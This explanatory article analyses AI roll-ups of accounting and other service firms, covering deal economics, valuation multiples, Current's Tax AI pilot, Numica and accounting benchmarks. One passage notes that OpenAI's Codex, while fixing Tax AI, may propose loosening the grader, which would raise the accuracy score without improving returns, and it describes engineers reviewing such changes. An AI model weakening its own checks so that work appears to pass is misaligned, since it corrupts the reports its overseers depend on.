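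A buyer also inherits the firm's existing prices. Emergence gives the example of a company that processes paperwork for medical practices at $100,000 a year under a multi-year contract. A buyer could use AI to do the work faster and with fewer errors but couldn't charge more for it, whereas a new firm could charge per document. This is less of a problem than it may seem, because the buyer keeps whatever it saves on staff and the contract eventually expires. Hourly billing is worse for the buyer, because the firm earns less when the work takes fewer hours.

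Siniscalco also expects more clients to leave than buyers plan for, because AI has made it quicker to move records to another firm and many clients have stayed with their accountant or broker only for lack of a better option. Both points are plausible, but they also apply to new firms, whose clients can move just as easily and have known them for less time. Emergence gave no figures for how many clients leave after a purchase. Orekoff told Gioino that clients had been "more appreciative than anything else," but this is a buyer's impression rather than a measure of retention.

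Emergence argues that founders can win clients without buying firms. Its best evidence is Harper, an AI-based insurance broker that limits new business because it can't serve everyone who asks. Emergence says the bottleneck at such firms is hiring enough brokers and accountants. But buying a firm brings in trained staff as well as clients, so the same shortage can be an argument for buying. Numica's chief executive makes this case in *The fastest way to bring AI to accounting?* (Orekoff, 2026), which describes a profession with more customers than it can serve. The headline's answer is to stop selling AI to accountants. Siniscalco would reply that the acquired staff are the wrong ones, because their habits are slow and costly to change.

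Tower Research's *The AI Services Opportunity Starts at Zero* adds that private equity firms already compete for good service businesses and know how to price them. Each acquired firm also has its own systems and records, so converting the tenth may not be much easier than converting the first. Engineers used to growing companies may dislike working where managers keep cutting jobs. Tower Research has invested in Arvor Insurance, which it presents as an example of building from scratch.

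Numica avoids some of this competition by buying firms too small for most private equity funds. The point about conversion is probably weaker in tax than elsewhere because every US practice fills in the same federal forms, though clients' records can be messy.

Tower Research concedes that buying a firm "does a perfect job of getting distribution," meaning paying customers, but its alternative is to hire professionals whose clients will follow them to a new firm. This should work where clients care more about the person than the company's name. Buying is also riskiest in those businesses, because an unhappy accountant can leave and take the clients. But such professionals are hard to hire. Harrison and Segal wrote that Atrium, an earlier legal startup, did well with high-volume, repeatable work, but that its success in more important cases depended on attracting and keeping top lawyers.

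A new firm's growth can also mislead its investors. Emergence's *The AI-Native Services Playbook* warns that a startup's revenue may grow because its employees do most of the work by hand. From outside, such a company looks much like one whose AI works, at least until it has to disclose its gross margin.

Siniscalco accepts some purchases. Emergence advises founders to build the software and the team first and buy firms later, which is roughly what General Catalyst says it does. The criticism applies more to Current, which bought firms first.

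### The case for selling software

Selling software takes far less capital than buying firms. A vendor can sell the same program to hundreds of firms without taking on their payrolls. Basis raised $100 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.15 billion, and its customers include about 30% of the 25 largest accounting firms, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). KKR was paying at least $2.5 billion for a majority of one large firm, Crowe. In November, Blue J of Toronto raised $176 million at a valuation of more than $700 million to sell AI agents to tax professionals (Stanciuc, 2026, *Blue J raises $176M to put AI agents to work*). In Fortune, Benaich, who runs the venture firm Air Street Capital, and Mrkšić both advised investors to own the software.

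These sales are hard to reconcile with Vitucci's two unsuccessful years. NYSSCPA (2026), the New York state society of CPAs, reported that most accounting firms choose ready-made AI tools over building their own. Vitucci may have been too early or had a weaker product. Large firms are also easier customers in some ways, since they have technical staff and many years ahead to recover the cost. In *Why AI Hasn't Broken Through in the $145B Accounting Sector*, the venture investor Flybridge considered accounting firms hard to sell to and thought companies' own finance departments would buy sooner.

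A firm that buys AI software may not change how it works. EliseAI sells AI agents to more than 350 large property owners, and its chief executive, Minna Song, said customers often add the software to an outdated process without changing the process. CPA Practice Advisor's *Why Change Management May Be Accounting's Biggest AI Challenge* describes accounting firm leaders who put off new systems because they worry about upsetting clients. Vendors also face many rivals offering similar products, which pushes prices down and leaves more of the savings with the customer.

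### Which industries suit which route

Harrison and Segal suggest that buying works best in an industry with 150 to 200 suitable mid-sized, owner-run targets. They recommend selling software where most firms are tiny, because each purchase takes a lot of work and adds little revenue. The table combines their tests with those of Emergence and Tower Research.

| Route | Industry features that favor it | Example |
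|---|---|---|
| Sell software | Most firms are tiny, or are already comfortable with new technology; demand rises and falls sharply with the economy | Basis |
| Start a firm | The work is repeatable, brands matter little, and more clients want the service than existing firms can handle | Harper |
| Buy firms | Mid-sized firms with low margins; clients rarely switch; licenses take years to get | Metropolis |

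In accounting, the best approach depends on the firm's size. The largest firms cost billions to buy and already pay for AI tools. A solo practice may bring in too little to justify the legal fees of buying it, and a service like Deduction can compete for its simpler tax returns. Buying makes the most sense for a practice in between, with a few million dollars in revenue, loyal clients and an owner who wants to retire. Even then, the savings from AI have to exceed the purchase price.

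## How is a purchase supposed to make money?

Three numbers give a rough value for a service firm:

value = revenue × EBITDA margin × multiple

A firm's yearly EBITDA is its revenue times its margin, and its price is that EBITDA times a multiple. An AI roll-up aims to raise revenue, margin and the multiple. AI should raise the margin by making the work cheaper, while new clients and services raise revenue. The multiple may rise because the group is larger than the firms it bought, or because investors come to see it as a technology company. The group then uses profits and loans to buy more firms.

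### A worked example

In this invented example, a buyer acquires ten accounting firms, each with revenue of $5 million and an EBITDA margin of 15%. Together they have revenue of $50 million, costs of $42.5 million and EBITDA of $7.5 million. The buyer pays 5 times EBITDA, or $37.5 million.

Over the next four years, AI cuts the firms' costs to $35 million while revenue stays the same. EBITDA doubles to $15 million, a 30% margin. At 5 times EBITDA, the group is worth $75 million. If investors value it at 8 times because of its size, it is worth $120 million, and the buyer has gained $82.5 million.

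The higher margin alone would have added $37.5 million. The higher multiple alone would have added $22.5 million, because the original $7.5 million of EBITDA would be valued at 8 times instead of 5. The remaining $22.5 million requires both changes, because it comes from valuing the added EBITDA at the higher multiple. More than half of the gain disappears if investors won't pay more than 5 times EBITDA, even if the AI delivers the higher margin.

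Doubling the margin requires cutting total costs by only 18%, because the firms earned so little before. If they spend $30 million on the staff who do client work, the same share of revenue as the tax practice in the first section, the buyer must cut that spending by a quarter. General Catalyst's Bhargava thinks AI can automate 30% to 50% of the work at service companies and up to 70% of core tasks at call centers, according to TechCrunch's *The AI services transformation may be harder than VCs think*. At those rates, even a 40% margin looks possible.

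But automating 30% of the tasks doesn't cut the payroll by 30%. Someone may have to check the AI's work, and an accountant with 30% less to do still draws a full salary. The firm profits from the freed time only if it employs fewer people or sells more work.

Selling more work could earn more than cutting payroll. If costs stayed at $42.5 million and nobody lost a job, the margin would reach 30% once revenue grew by 21%, to about $60.7 million. EBITDA would then be $18.2 million instead of $15 million. General Catalyst emphasizes this kind of growth. It expects accountants whose AI fills in the tax forms to sell small clients the financial modeling and advice that large companies buy. It sees a similar opening in law, where the average small US business spends $13,300 a year. That is plausible, but it depends on persuading clients to buy more, and a buyer with loan payments due may cut payroll,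 which it controls, instead of waiting for them.

### Raising the multiple

Large firms tend to sell at higher multiples because they depend less on one owner or a few clients. Shaw (2025) reported in *Firms that can and can't fetch 20-times EBITDA with private equity* that wealth managers can sell for 20 times EBITDA, but often only if they are large and the buyer has private equity backing.

AI may add little to the multiple by itself. Snape (2026), in *Will AI change agency valuations?*, found that buyers of insurance agencies look at the quality of an agency's data, how easily they could integrate the agency, and whether its technology has improved performance. AI that saves money already raises EBITDA, so a buyer who also paid a higher multiple for it would be paying for the same savings twice, unless the savings were likely to keep growing.

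Multiple arbitrage also rewards managers for buying firms even if they don't improve them. In the example, one more firm costs $3.75 million but adds $6 million to the value of a group that investors price at 8 times EBITDA. The managers can show a gain of $2.25 million on the day of the purchase, before any engineer has changed how the firm works. That gain disappears if the group's multiple falls back to 5.

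A permanent owner such as AIAI Holdings can earn its return from yearly profits instead, so it doesn't need a higher multiple. In the example, yearly EBITDA would rise from 20% of the purchase price before the AI to 40% after, though taxes, interest and software would take part of it. The multiple still matters when a permanent owner raises money, because a higher valuation lets it give new investors a smaller share of the company.

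In *Intelligence Arbitrage*, the blogger sdan described a health care roll-up that puts margin first, revenue growth second and a higher valuation multiple third. This order is prudent because managers have the most control over margin and the least over the multiple investors will pay.

### Paying for the next firm

The venture firm Slow Ventures calls its version of the strategy a "Growth Buyout". Harrison and Segal explained that Slow Ventures buys an established company, gives it proprietary software and uses the improved cash flow to finance the next purchase. In the example, the extra $7.5 million a year would be enough to buy two more firms annually at the original price, if none of it went to taxes, lenders or engineers.

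TechCrunch reported that the extra cash also lets an AI roll-up outbid traditional buyers. Suppose the price of one of the example's firms rises to $6 million, or 8 times its EBITDA. A buyer that expects to double the margin can afford this because the price is only 4 times the EBITDA it hopes for.

But whatever a buyer adds to its bid goes to the seller. If several AI roll-ups bid the price up to 10 times EBITDA, the ten firms cost $75 million, which is what they will be worth at 5 times EBITDA once the margin has doubled. The sellers would then have collected the whole gain from software that the buyers still had to build.

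The method works best in trades with steady income, because the same cash has to cover debt, purchases and software. Recruitment rises and falls sharply with the economy, so *AI-Powered Roll-ups Part V* recommends starting a new recruitment company instead of buying existing ones. Tax preparation should be safer, since clients have to file in bad years too.

### Subtracting software and debt

The $82.5 million gain in the example leaves out software and interest costs. Suppose the software costs $20 million to build, and the buyer borrows $15 million, 40% of the purchase price, at 10% a year. Interest comes to $6 million over four years. These costs reduce the gain to $56.5 million, or to $11.5 million if the multiple stays at 5. Both figures ignore taxes and the firms' profits during the four years.

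Software can cost much more than this. TechCrunch reported that General Catalyst gave Titan, its IT support company, $74 million to help it develop AI tools. In the example, doubling a firm's margin adds $3.75 million to its value if the multiple stays the same, so a buyer would need to do this at about 20 firms to recover $74 million. Larger groups have an advantage because they can use the same software in every firm they own.

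EBITDA can leave out the cost of building software. Companies can often record that cost as an asset and write it off over several years, and EBITDA excludes such write-offs. So a roll-up could report a doubled margin while spending much of the extra cash on engineers. The fees it pays an AI developer each time it uses a model do reduce EBITDA, because they are ordinary running costs.

### General Catalyst's targets

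Software investors often judge a company by the "Rule of 40", under which its yearly growth rate and profit margin should add up to at least 40%. General Catalyst wants AI roll-ups to reach 60%. Its companies aim to raise businesses' yearly growth from single digits to 10–20% and to double their profit margins, often to 30–40%.

The two ranges add up to 60 only at their top ends, and to 40, the same as the software standard, at their bottom ends. The margin target is also demanding for many firms. Doubling the margin produces 30% to 40% only if it starts at 15% to 20%, but the accounting firms and call centers these buyers look for typically start at 10% to 15%.

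General Catalyst counts purchases toward the growth target. In the example, a group with a 30% margin that adds two firms to its original ten grows by about 20%, so its growth and margin add up to 50, even if existing clients spend no more than before. General Catalyst has reported that Beacon, which buys small businesses, raised the sum of their growth and margin by an average of 10 percentage points, but it did not report the two separately.

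### When competitors use AI too

In the example so far, the firms' fees stay the same. But rival firms can buy similar software from companies such as Basis, and some will use the savings to charge less. If this lowers fees across the market by 15%, the group's revenue drops to $42.5 million while its costs stay at $35 million. Its EBITDA then returns to $7.5 million, and the whole gain from the higher margin goes to clients.

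| Invented example, in millions of dollars | Revenue | Costs | EBITDA | Value at 5 times | Value at 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At purchase | 50 | 42.5 | 7.5 | 37.5 | 60 |
| AI cuts costs, fees hold | 50 | 35 | 15 | 75 | 120 |
| AI cuts costs, fees fall 7.5% | 46.25 | 35 | 11.25 | 56.25 | 90 |
| AI cuts costs, fees fall 15% | 42.5 | 35 | 7.5 | 37.5 | 60 |
| No AI, fees fall 15% | 42.5 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

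With the 15% fall in fees, the buyer is worse off than when it started, because it has also paid for software and interest. Yet a firm that never adopted AI would earn nothing. A firm could therefore need AI to stay in business and still earn its owners no extra profit. This is the main weakness in the plan, and better software doesn't solve it if competitors' software improves too.

An early buyer can still profit if fees fall slowly enough. At the old fees, the group earns an extra $7.5 million a year, so it needs about three and a half years to recover the $26 million it spent on software and interest. Loyal clients and a shortage of accountants would slow the fall in fees. A roll-up could also win clients from firms without AI, or buy those firms cheaply as their profits shrink.

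### The argument over software multiples

The most ambitious version of the plan depends on investors valuing a service business like a software company. *‘AI roll-up’ investors think services firms can trade more like software companies* (Benaich and Mrkšić, 2025) puts the usual multiple at 6 times EBITDA for outsourcing companies and at least 20 times for software companies. If the ten firms in the example reached a 40% margin and sold at 20 times EBITDA, they would be worth $400 million, more than ten times their purchase price. At 5 times EBITDA, they would be worth $100 million.

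Benaich and Mrkšić called this plan "a mirage". They accept that AI can make a service firm more efficient, but think it remains a service firm and investors will value it as one. Their main evidence comes from the stock market. Concentrix, Genpact and Infosys, three outsourcing companies that had invested heavily in automation, traded at 5 to 23 times EBITDA, while Salesforce, ServiceNow and Workday traded at 22 to 92 times. The article's headline gap of 69 is the difference between the highest multiples in each group, which exaggerates the gap because the two ranges overlap slightly.

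They looked most closely at Concentrix, which runs call centers. More than 1,000 customers were using the generative AI products it had launched in 2024, but its EBITDA margin was still about 10% and its multiple was in the low single digits.

The other evidence is a study by PolyAI, a company that sells AI for answering customers' calls. In 2019, PolyAI spent six months considering whether to buy call centers. Its staff visited more than ten and got to know three large operators, and it then decided against buying. It gave its board three reasons:

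- The client controls the technology and has to approve any AI.
- Operators bill by the hour, so automation reduces their revenue.
- Contracts that once ran for ten years now often last three or less, which leaves little time to recover the cost of the software.

Mrkšić is PolyAI's chief executive, and Benaich's firm, Air Street Capital, lists PolyAI among its notable investments. So both gain if investors choose software over call centers. The study is PolyAI's account of why its own decision was right, though that doesn't make the stock market figures wrong.

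The study is also old. A reader of *The AI rollup mirage and the risk of repeating old mistakes*, Air Street Press' reprint of the article, objected that earlier automation probably never came close to human ability. That is a fair point about automation in 2019, but PolyAI's three reasons concern contracts more than technology. Those reasons are convincing for call centers but apply only partly to other trades. An accounting firm usually chooses its own tax software, and Crescendo avoids hourly billing by charging for each request it resolves.

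### What stock markets paid in late 2026

Concentrix still had a very low valuation in 2026. Multiples.vc's *Concentrix Valuation Multiples* (2026) put it at 0.6 times its revenue of $9.9 billion, which works out to about 5 times its EBITDA of $1.2 billion. In early October, its shares traded at 2.68 times the profit expected for the coming year, according to Insider Monkey's *Concentrix (CNXC)*.

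Its margin seems to have improved, though. StockStory's *CNXC Q3 Deep Dive* (2026) reported an adjusted EBITDA margin of 14.8% in the third quarter, while revenue fell 1.2% from a year earlier. That margin is an adjusted figure, and the company had an operating loss equal to 37.1% of revenue in the same quarter. Even so, this looks like the case Benaich and Mrkšić described, in which a service company becomes more efficient but investors still don't pay more for it.

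Other outsourcing companies have higher multiples. Multiples.vc's *Largest BPO Services Public Comps* listed Genpact at a multiple of 8.5 in mid-2026. Earlier that year, a broader list in Multiples.vc's *Public Comps and Valuation Multiples for BPO Services* ranged from about 4 to 19 times EBITDA, with the largest company, apparently the payroll processor ADP, at 18. A business that sells a service through its own software can therefore get close to a software multiple, but ADP did not reach its multiple by buying small firms and automating them.

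Shares in India's five largest IT service companies, including Infosys, became much cheaper during 2026. At the end of September, the five traded at 12.9 times the past year's earnings, the lowest since the 2008 financial crisis, according to Business Standard's *IT companies attracting investors after valuations hit multi-year lows* (2026). The ratio had been 23.3 in December 2025. It uses profit after interest and taxes, so it isn't comparable with an EBITDA multiple. The companies' market value then rose by 16.3% in the first weeks of October, which would bring the ratio to about 15. *Global sell-off in AI stocks over ROI concerns puts Indian IT companies* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) linked the shift toward these shares to doubts about the returns on AI investment.

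An index of US software companies lost more than 26% between late January and April, when investors feared that customers would use AI to build their own programs. By 6 October it was at its highest since November 2025, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). Two days later, it traded at 25.4 times earnings, close to its ten-year average of 26.3, according to the Chinese finance site 中财网.

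In autumn 2026, investors were paying far more for a dollar of software profit than for a dollar of service profit, which supports Benaich and Mrkšić. But the gap has not always been this wide. The five Indian companies averaged 23.2 times earnings over the past ten years, not far below the US software index. The comparison is rough, because Indian shares in general have been expensive and the US index includes some service companies, such as Accenture. It still suggests that investors will pay well for a service company they expect to grow. They now doubt that the Indian companies will. One investment adviser told Business Standard that most were struggling to grow by 2% to 3% a year in dollars.

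A seller also can't count on the multiple staying the same. 中财网 cited a study of 49 software companies whose median share price rose by 45% between late June and early October. Their expected earnings rose by only 8%, so most of the increase came from higher multiples. An owner could have received very different prices for the same profit in April and October.

### The investors' reply

Supporters of AI roll-ups argue that a purchase can make money even if the company isn't valued at software multiples. Tower Research reported that many of them expect growing competition and the rising cost of running AI models to shrink software companies' margins, while automation raises those of service companies. On this view, a buyer gets paying customers and some power over prices, and ends up with a large, very profitable service company. Investors seemed to share the worry about software in the spring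 of 2026, but the recovery since then counts against it. The argument also assumes that service firms can maintain their fees while software companies can't, even though both face competitors with the same AI.

AIM Research's *AI Rollups Could Eat the World* is optimistic about the strategy but, like Benaich and Mrkšić, expects that investors won't value these companies like software companies. Its reason is that they use their software internally instead of selling it widely. A software company can add a customer at little extra cost, whereas an accounting firm with good AI still needs someone to answer the new client's questions. Benaich and Mrkšić concede that AI roll-ups may make money, but they expect the returns of private equity with better technology, which would disappoint venture investors who hope for ten times their money.

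Private investors have paid much more than the stock market would suggest. Thrive Holdings hasn't published its total revenue, but Current's was above $500 million in June 2026. If all its companies together had revenue of $1 billion and a 40% margin, which is probably generous, the $12 billion valuation would be 30 times EBITDA. At a 15% margin, it would be 80 times. Prices like these make sense only if Thrive Holdings buys many more firms and makes them much more profitable.

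## How does the work change in an accounting firm?

The profits investors hope to make from an AI roll-up depend on how much of an accountant's work software can take over. In a tax practice, the obvious work to automate is preparation, which means going through a client's documents, finding the relevant figures and entering them in the tax software. Data entry alone can take eight hours on a medium-sized or large return, according to Srinivasan and colleagues, the engineers who described Current's tax pilot. Much of this work falls in the busiest months of the year.

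Thrive Holdings and OpenAI spent about six months building a system called Tax AI to do this part of the job for Current's firms. It prepares federal Form 1040 for individuals and Form 1041 for estates and trusts. An accountant still reviews and approves every return, but starts from a finished draft instead of a pile of documents.

### A tax return's path through Tax AI

Suppose a client has a job, owns some shares and rents out a house. The accountant uploads the client's files, along with any notes about the client's situation. The files might include a W-2 (an employer's statement of wages), several 1099s (statements of other income, such as dividends) and a spreadsheet of repairs to the house. The return then goes through four steps:

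1. Tax AI organizes the files, splits up any that contain several documents, and identifies what each document is.
2. It extracts the values that the return needs, such as the rent received, and attaches a citation to the place where it found each one.
3. It maps each value to the right field in the firm's tax software.
4. The accountant checks the draft, corrects it and approves the final filing.

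The citations save time because an accountant can check a figure against its source without searching the client's files again. They are less helpful with omissions, because if Tax AI overlooks a page of the repair spreadsheet, the draft has no figure for the accountant to check.

The firm's ordinary tax software still calculates the tax. This made sense when the project began, because AI models could not do the calculation reliably. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a test built on cases from the tax software company Column Tax, leading models calculated fewer than a third of simplified federal returns correctly.

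Tax AI handled mostly W-2s and 1099s at first. Later in the season it also handled harder material, including K-1s, the forms that report each partner's share of a business's income. Automating this harder work saved more time per return because it had taken accountants longer to do by hand.

### How corrections improve the software

In the first version, accountants could correct wrong values, but the system didn't record enough for engineers to tell why an accountant had changed a value. Tax AI might have misread a document or put the right number in the wrong field. The accountant might have preferred a different treatment, or the tax software might have carried a value forward from the previous year's return. Engineers had to ask the accountants for the reason, which was slow.

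The engineers then rebuilt the product to keep this history. Srinivasan and colleagues use rental property as an example of the result. Owners report it on a form called Schedule E, and the evidence often consists of handwritten notes, emails and spreadsheets. One field on the form is for "fair rental days", the number of days the owner rented out the property at a fair price.

Suppose Tax AI keeps missing this field and accountants keep filling it in. For each return, the system records Tax AI's draft, the accountant's change and the value in the filed return. It then groups similar corrections. A single blank field could have many causes, but the same blank on dozens of returns probably means the software has a fault. Once people have reviewed the pattern, it becomes a test made up of sample client files and the answers Tax AI should have produced from them.

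Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, receives the test along with the relevant code and the records of the failed returns. It looks for the cause, which might be that Tax AI had no place to store rental days or was reading the wrong document. It then changes the code and reruns the test, along with broader tests that check whether the change broke anything else. If the results are good, Codex proposes the change to the engineers, who decide whether to ship it. Codex can read the client's documents and the filed return, but it can't alter them.

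Codex may also propose changes to the grader, the program that decides whether an answer counts as correct. These changes can be useful because a grader might count an accountant's harmless preference as a mistake by Tax AI. But a more lenient grader would raise the accuracy score without improving any returns, so engineers need to review these changes with particular care.

The loop covers only extracting values and mapping them to the tax software. Engineers remain responsible for the system's design, and unclear cases go back to the product team. Accountants still decide questions of tax judgment, such as whether work on a rental house was a repair, which the owner can usually deduct at once, or an improvement, which the owner must deduct over many years.

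People did much of the work of improving Tax AI, which Srinivasan and colleagues call "self-improving". It took about six weeks and substantial oversight by engineers to reach 90% precision and recall on rental property. That means one in ten of the values Tax AI enters is wrong, and it misses or gets wrong one in ten of the values that belong on the return. The engineers could reuse much of this work for Schedule C (self-employment) and Schedule A (itemized deductions). Srinivasan and colleagues didn't publish how long those forms took.

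The loop also misses any error that the accountant misses, because it treats the filed return as correct. If Tax AI enters $1,200 for repairs instead of $2,100 and the accountant doesn't notice, the wrong figure stays in the filed return. The comparison then counts Tax AI's figure as correct, and Codex gets no error to fix. The measured accuracy therefore depends on how carefully people check the drafts.

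### How much time the pilot saved

Tax AI processed 7,000 returns during the 2026 tax season. Current's accountants prepare tens of thousands of returns each season, so the pilot covered at most about a third of them. Current named Larson Gross, of Bellingham, Washington, as one of the first firms in the pilot. Neither company explained how it chose the firms or the returns. If the most enthusiastic firms volunteered, or accountants mainly uploaded returns with tidy paperwork, the savings could be smaller when the remaining firms adopt the tool.

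Srinivasan and colleagues reported that Tax AI cut accountants' preparation time by about a third and raised throughput, the number of returns they could complete in a given time, by about 50%. These may be the same finding, because an accountant who needs two hours per return instead of three can complete 50% more returns in the same time. The throughput figure would be separate evidence only if someone had counted the finished returns, and the engineers didn't say whether anyone did.

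The 31% average time saving that Current announced is large for a first season, but it applies only to preparation. If preparation takes 60% of an accountant's working hours, a 31% cut frees about 19% of their total hours. It is also unclear whether the figure accounts for time spent checking Tax AI's drafts. If it doesn't, the true saving is lower.

Both companies also described an accountant who spent 180 hours preparing returns in 2025 and 15 in 2026. This 92% cut is about three times the average, so her result is a poor guide to what a typical accountant can expect. Neither company said how many returns she prepared each year or how complicated they were. She used some of the time she saved to call all her clients and some to take on new ones, which is the outcome Current wants from the tool.

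The Next Web pointed out that nobody has audited these figures and that Thrive Holdings hasn't published a baseline for them. A useful baseline would show how many hours similar returns took without Tax AI, ideally in the same season. Without that comparison, readers can't rule out that some of the savings came from Current's other changes, such as its use of teams abroad.

### How accurate the drafts were

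Tax AI's accuracy improved quickly after launch. At first, it completed at least 75% of the fields correctly on only a quarter of the returns that the engineers scored. Within six weeks, 86% of returns met that standard, even though Tax AI was taking on harder returns as the season went on.

But 75% is a low threshold. A return with 50 fields can meet it with 12 of them wrong or missing. A draft that meets it is a useful start, but an accountant may still have a good deal to fix. The engineers also tracked the shares of returns with 90% and 100% of fields correct. They said these shares rose even faster, but in their text they gave numbers only for the 75% level.

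The headline accuracy figure, "up to" 97%, is a maximum. It can't have been the average across returns at the six-week mark, when 14% of returns still had fewer than 75% of their fields right. Even if every other return had been perfect, the average would have been below 96.5%. Tax AI may have reached 97% later in the season or only on simple returns. The figure might also leave out fields that Tax AI didn't try to fill in.

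Even at 97% accuracy per field, most drafts would probably need correcting. A 50-field return would have 1.5 errors on average, and if errors were independent, only 22% of such returns would have none. In practice, one misread document can cause errors in several fields, so errors probably cluster and more returns have none. The accountant still has to check every return, because nobody knows in advance which ones have errors.

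Current's slightly later figure is up to 98%. At 98%, a 50-field return would have one error on average instead of 1.5, and a 36% chance of having none. The two figures could differ because of later data or another way of counting, but neither company explained the difference.

Accountants make mistakes too, and the pilot's published results don't include their error rate without AI. For *Paid Tax Return Preparers*, a 2014 study by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, undercover investigators visited 19 randomly selected preparers, and only two calculated the correct refund. The errors ranged from $52 too little to $3,718 too much, and 12 preparers left out income such as cash tips. The sample is too small to represent all preparers, and many at the time had no professional credential, so Current's accountants may well do better. Still, a draft with one or two errors could be better than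 the returns some taxpayers were paying for.

### How Numica divides the work

Tax AI does one job within a firm, whereas Numica has built software, Numica Ledger, to run most of an accounting practice. It imports transactions from clients' banks and assigns each to a category, such as rent or supplies. It produces each client's profit-and-loss statement and balance sheet, and prepares income, sales and payroll tax filings. It also sends the practice's bills and sorts incoming emails, so that a bank statement attached to a client's message goes straight to the right job.

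Accountants check the AI's output, handle unusual cases and talk to clients. Gioino reported that a CPA reviews and signs the final work. Firms generally don't tell clients how much of the work AI does. A later section covers the questions this raises about disclosure.

Numica's chief executive told Gioino that the software covered about 75% of the firms' workflows in its first year. In a May press release, Numica (2026) had claimed that the software touched more than 80% of "operational processes". The two figures may measure different things. Numica also grew from about 2,000 clients in May to 6,000 in November, so some of its newer practices may still have been moving to the software.

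Accountants still have to check the output, so neither percentage measures time saved. Numica has reported a higher profit margin at its first practice, but margins can rise for many reasons besides faster work.

Numica also reported that its software puts more than 90% of transactions in the right category. For a restaurant with 400 transactions a month, that could leave up to 40 in the wrong one. Some of these errors would matter little, such as cleaning supplies filed under office supplies. Others could change a client's tax bill, such as a new oven recorded as a routine repair. The accountant types less but has to concentrate more, because the job shifts from entering all 400 transactions to finding the ones that are wrong.

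### What happened at firms that already used AI

The best independent evidence about accountants who work with AI is Choi and Xie's *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), later published in the *Journal of Accounting Research*. They surveyed 277 accountants and studied hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and midsize firms, using data from a company that sells AI accounting software.

In one study, accountants who used AI moved about 8.5% of their time from routine data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality. That is around three and a half hours a week, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economics blog's review of the study. Their firms closed each month's books 7.5 days sooner and kept records that were 12% more detailed, for instance by separating bonuses and benefits instead of recording both as payroll.

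Choi and Xie's 8.5% is a share of the whole working week, while the 31% saving that Current reported is a share of the time spent on one task, so the two can't be compared directly. The accountants in the study also used older tools, mainly for bookkeeping. Murray (2025) noted in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that tax strategy and auditing were largely untouched. The study is therefore more relevant to Numica's bookkeeping than to Tax AI.

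AI users also supported 55% more clients a week. AI probably didn't cause all of that difference. Freeing 8.5% of an accountant's time makes room for only about 9% more work, so a 55% gain would require much larger time savings elsewhere. Accountants with many clients may have been more likely to adopt AI.

Choi and Xie recognized that the firms in their data had chosen to use AI and may have differed from other firms in ways that also made them faster. The survey has a similar weakness, since almost everyone who answered it used the partner company's software. To avoid these problems, Choi and Xie registered an experiment in which about 300 accountants would do the same bookkeeping tasks, some with AI and some without. In an early pilot, accountants with AI worked faster and more accurately, according to the blog's review.

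The study also examined how accountants check the AI's work. The software gave each suggestion a confidence score. Experienced accountants tended to step in when the score was low, while junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions the software had marked as uncertain. Junior staff also sometimes ignored good suggestions, CFO Dive reported. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reported more broadly that accountants tended to follow the software's suggestions when a transaction's category was uncertain.

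This is a problem for any firm that relies on human review to catch AI's mistakes, and especially for Numica, which buys practices from owners who are about to retire. Those owners are often the most experienced reviewers at their practices. Once they leave, Numica needs other people who can spot a wrong figure that looks right. Junior accountants have traditionally learned to do this partly by preparing returns and books, which the software now does.

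### How well AI does accounting without help

Some researchers have tested AI models on accounting work without anyone correcting their mistakes. The tests show what kinds of errors a reviewer should expect from the models used in products like Tax AI and Numica Ledger. They didn't measure those two products, which have human reviewers.

The closest test to Tax AI's work is *TaxLab*, which DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, developed in 2026. It has 55 invented taxpayers, with correct returns that a CPA has reviewed. The AI model receives some of the facts and has to ask a simulated taxpayer for the rest, so it fails if it doesn't notice that something is missing. Of the nine models tested, Claude Fable 5.1 got the most key fields right, at 91.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the most returns with no errors in the key fields, at 64.0% of returns.

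These results support the idea that errors cluster. If each key field had an independent 91.9% chance of being right, a return with 20 of them would be perfect only 18% of the time. Error rates also varied widely by item. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental expenses was more than five times its average. A firm that knows where its software often fails can tell accountants to check those items first, though they can't safely skip the rest.

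Tax advice is harder to automate than tax forms. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) tested models on 193 research questions, mostly about US corporate tax, and graded the answers against experts' checklists. The best model, again Claude Fable 5.1, scored 77.6% with partial credit, but only 49.2% of its answers passed every check. Models did best at calculations and worse at completing forms or deciding which rules and rulings applied. On one public question about state tax credits, 12 of the 18 models scored zero, and 11 of them failed the same essential check. So if a firm uses one model to check another's work, both may make the same mistake.

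Bookkeeping produced the lowest scores. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks from the month-end work of ten invented companies, such as comparing two sets of records and explaining the differences. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria. Each model tried every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right on all eight tries. That inconsistency is a serious problem in bookkeeping, where the same kind of task comes back every month.

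| Test | Type of work | Best score with partial credit | Best share fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPLab | Individual tax returns | 91.9% of key fields | 64.0% of returns |
| Vals AI | Mostly corporate tax research | 77.6% | 49.2% of questions |
| Benchek and colleagues | Month-end bookkeeping | 56.4% of criteria | 21.5% of tasks on at least one of eight tries; 2.6% on all eight |

The bookkeeping scores probably understate how well AI handles routine work. Benchek and colleagues chose tasks that three leading models had found difficult, and the models couldn't ask questions the way a staff accountant would. The July 2026 test also predates the newest models in the Columbia study. It came from Mercor, which supplies experts to train and test AI models, and Ramp, which sells finance software. Both companies benefit if AI developers and customers see room for improvement.

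The errors are more useful to a reviewer than the scores. The best models usually found the right documents and then reasoned badly about them. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the organization wasn't yet free to spend. An accountant who only checked that the $15,000 matched the source document would have missed the mistake. Citations like Tax AI's make it easy to catch a misread number but offer less protection against faulty reasoning.

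Running the models also costs money, which reduces a roll-up's profit. In an experiment with a limit of $50 per task, Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $32.36 a task and Muse Spark 1.1 cost $5.25, yet their scores were within four percentage points of each other. If a small bookkeeping client needs ten such tasks a month, Claude Fable 5 would cost about $270 a month more, which could be most of what the client pays.

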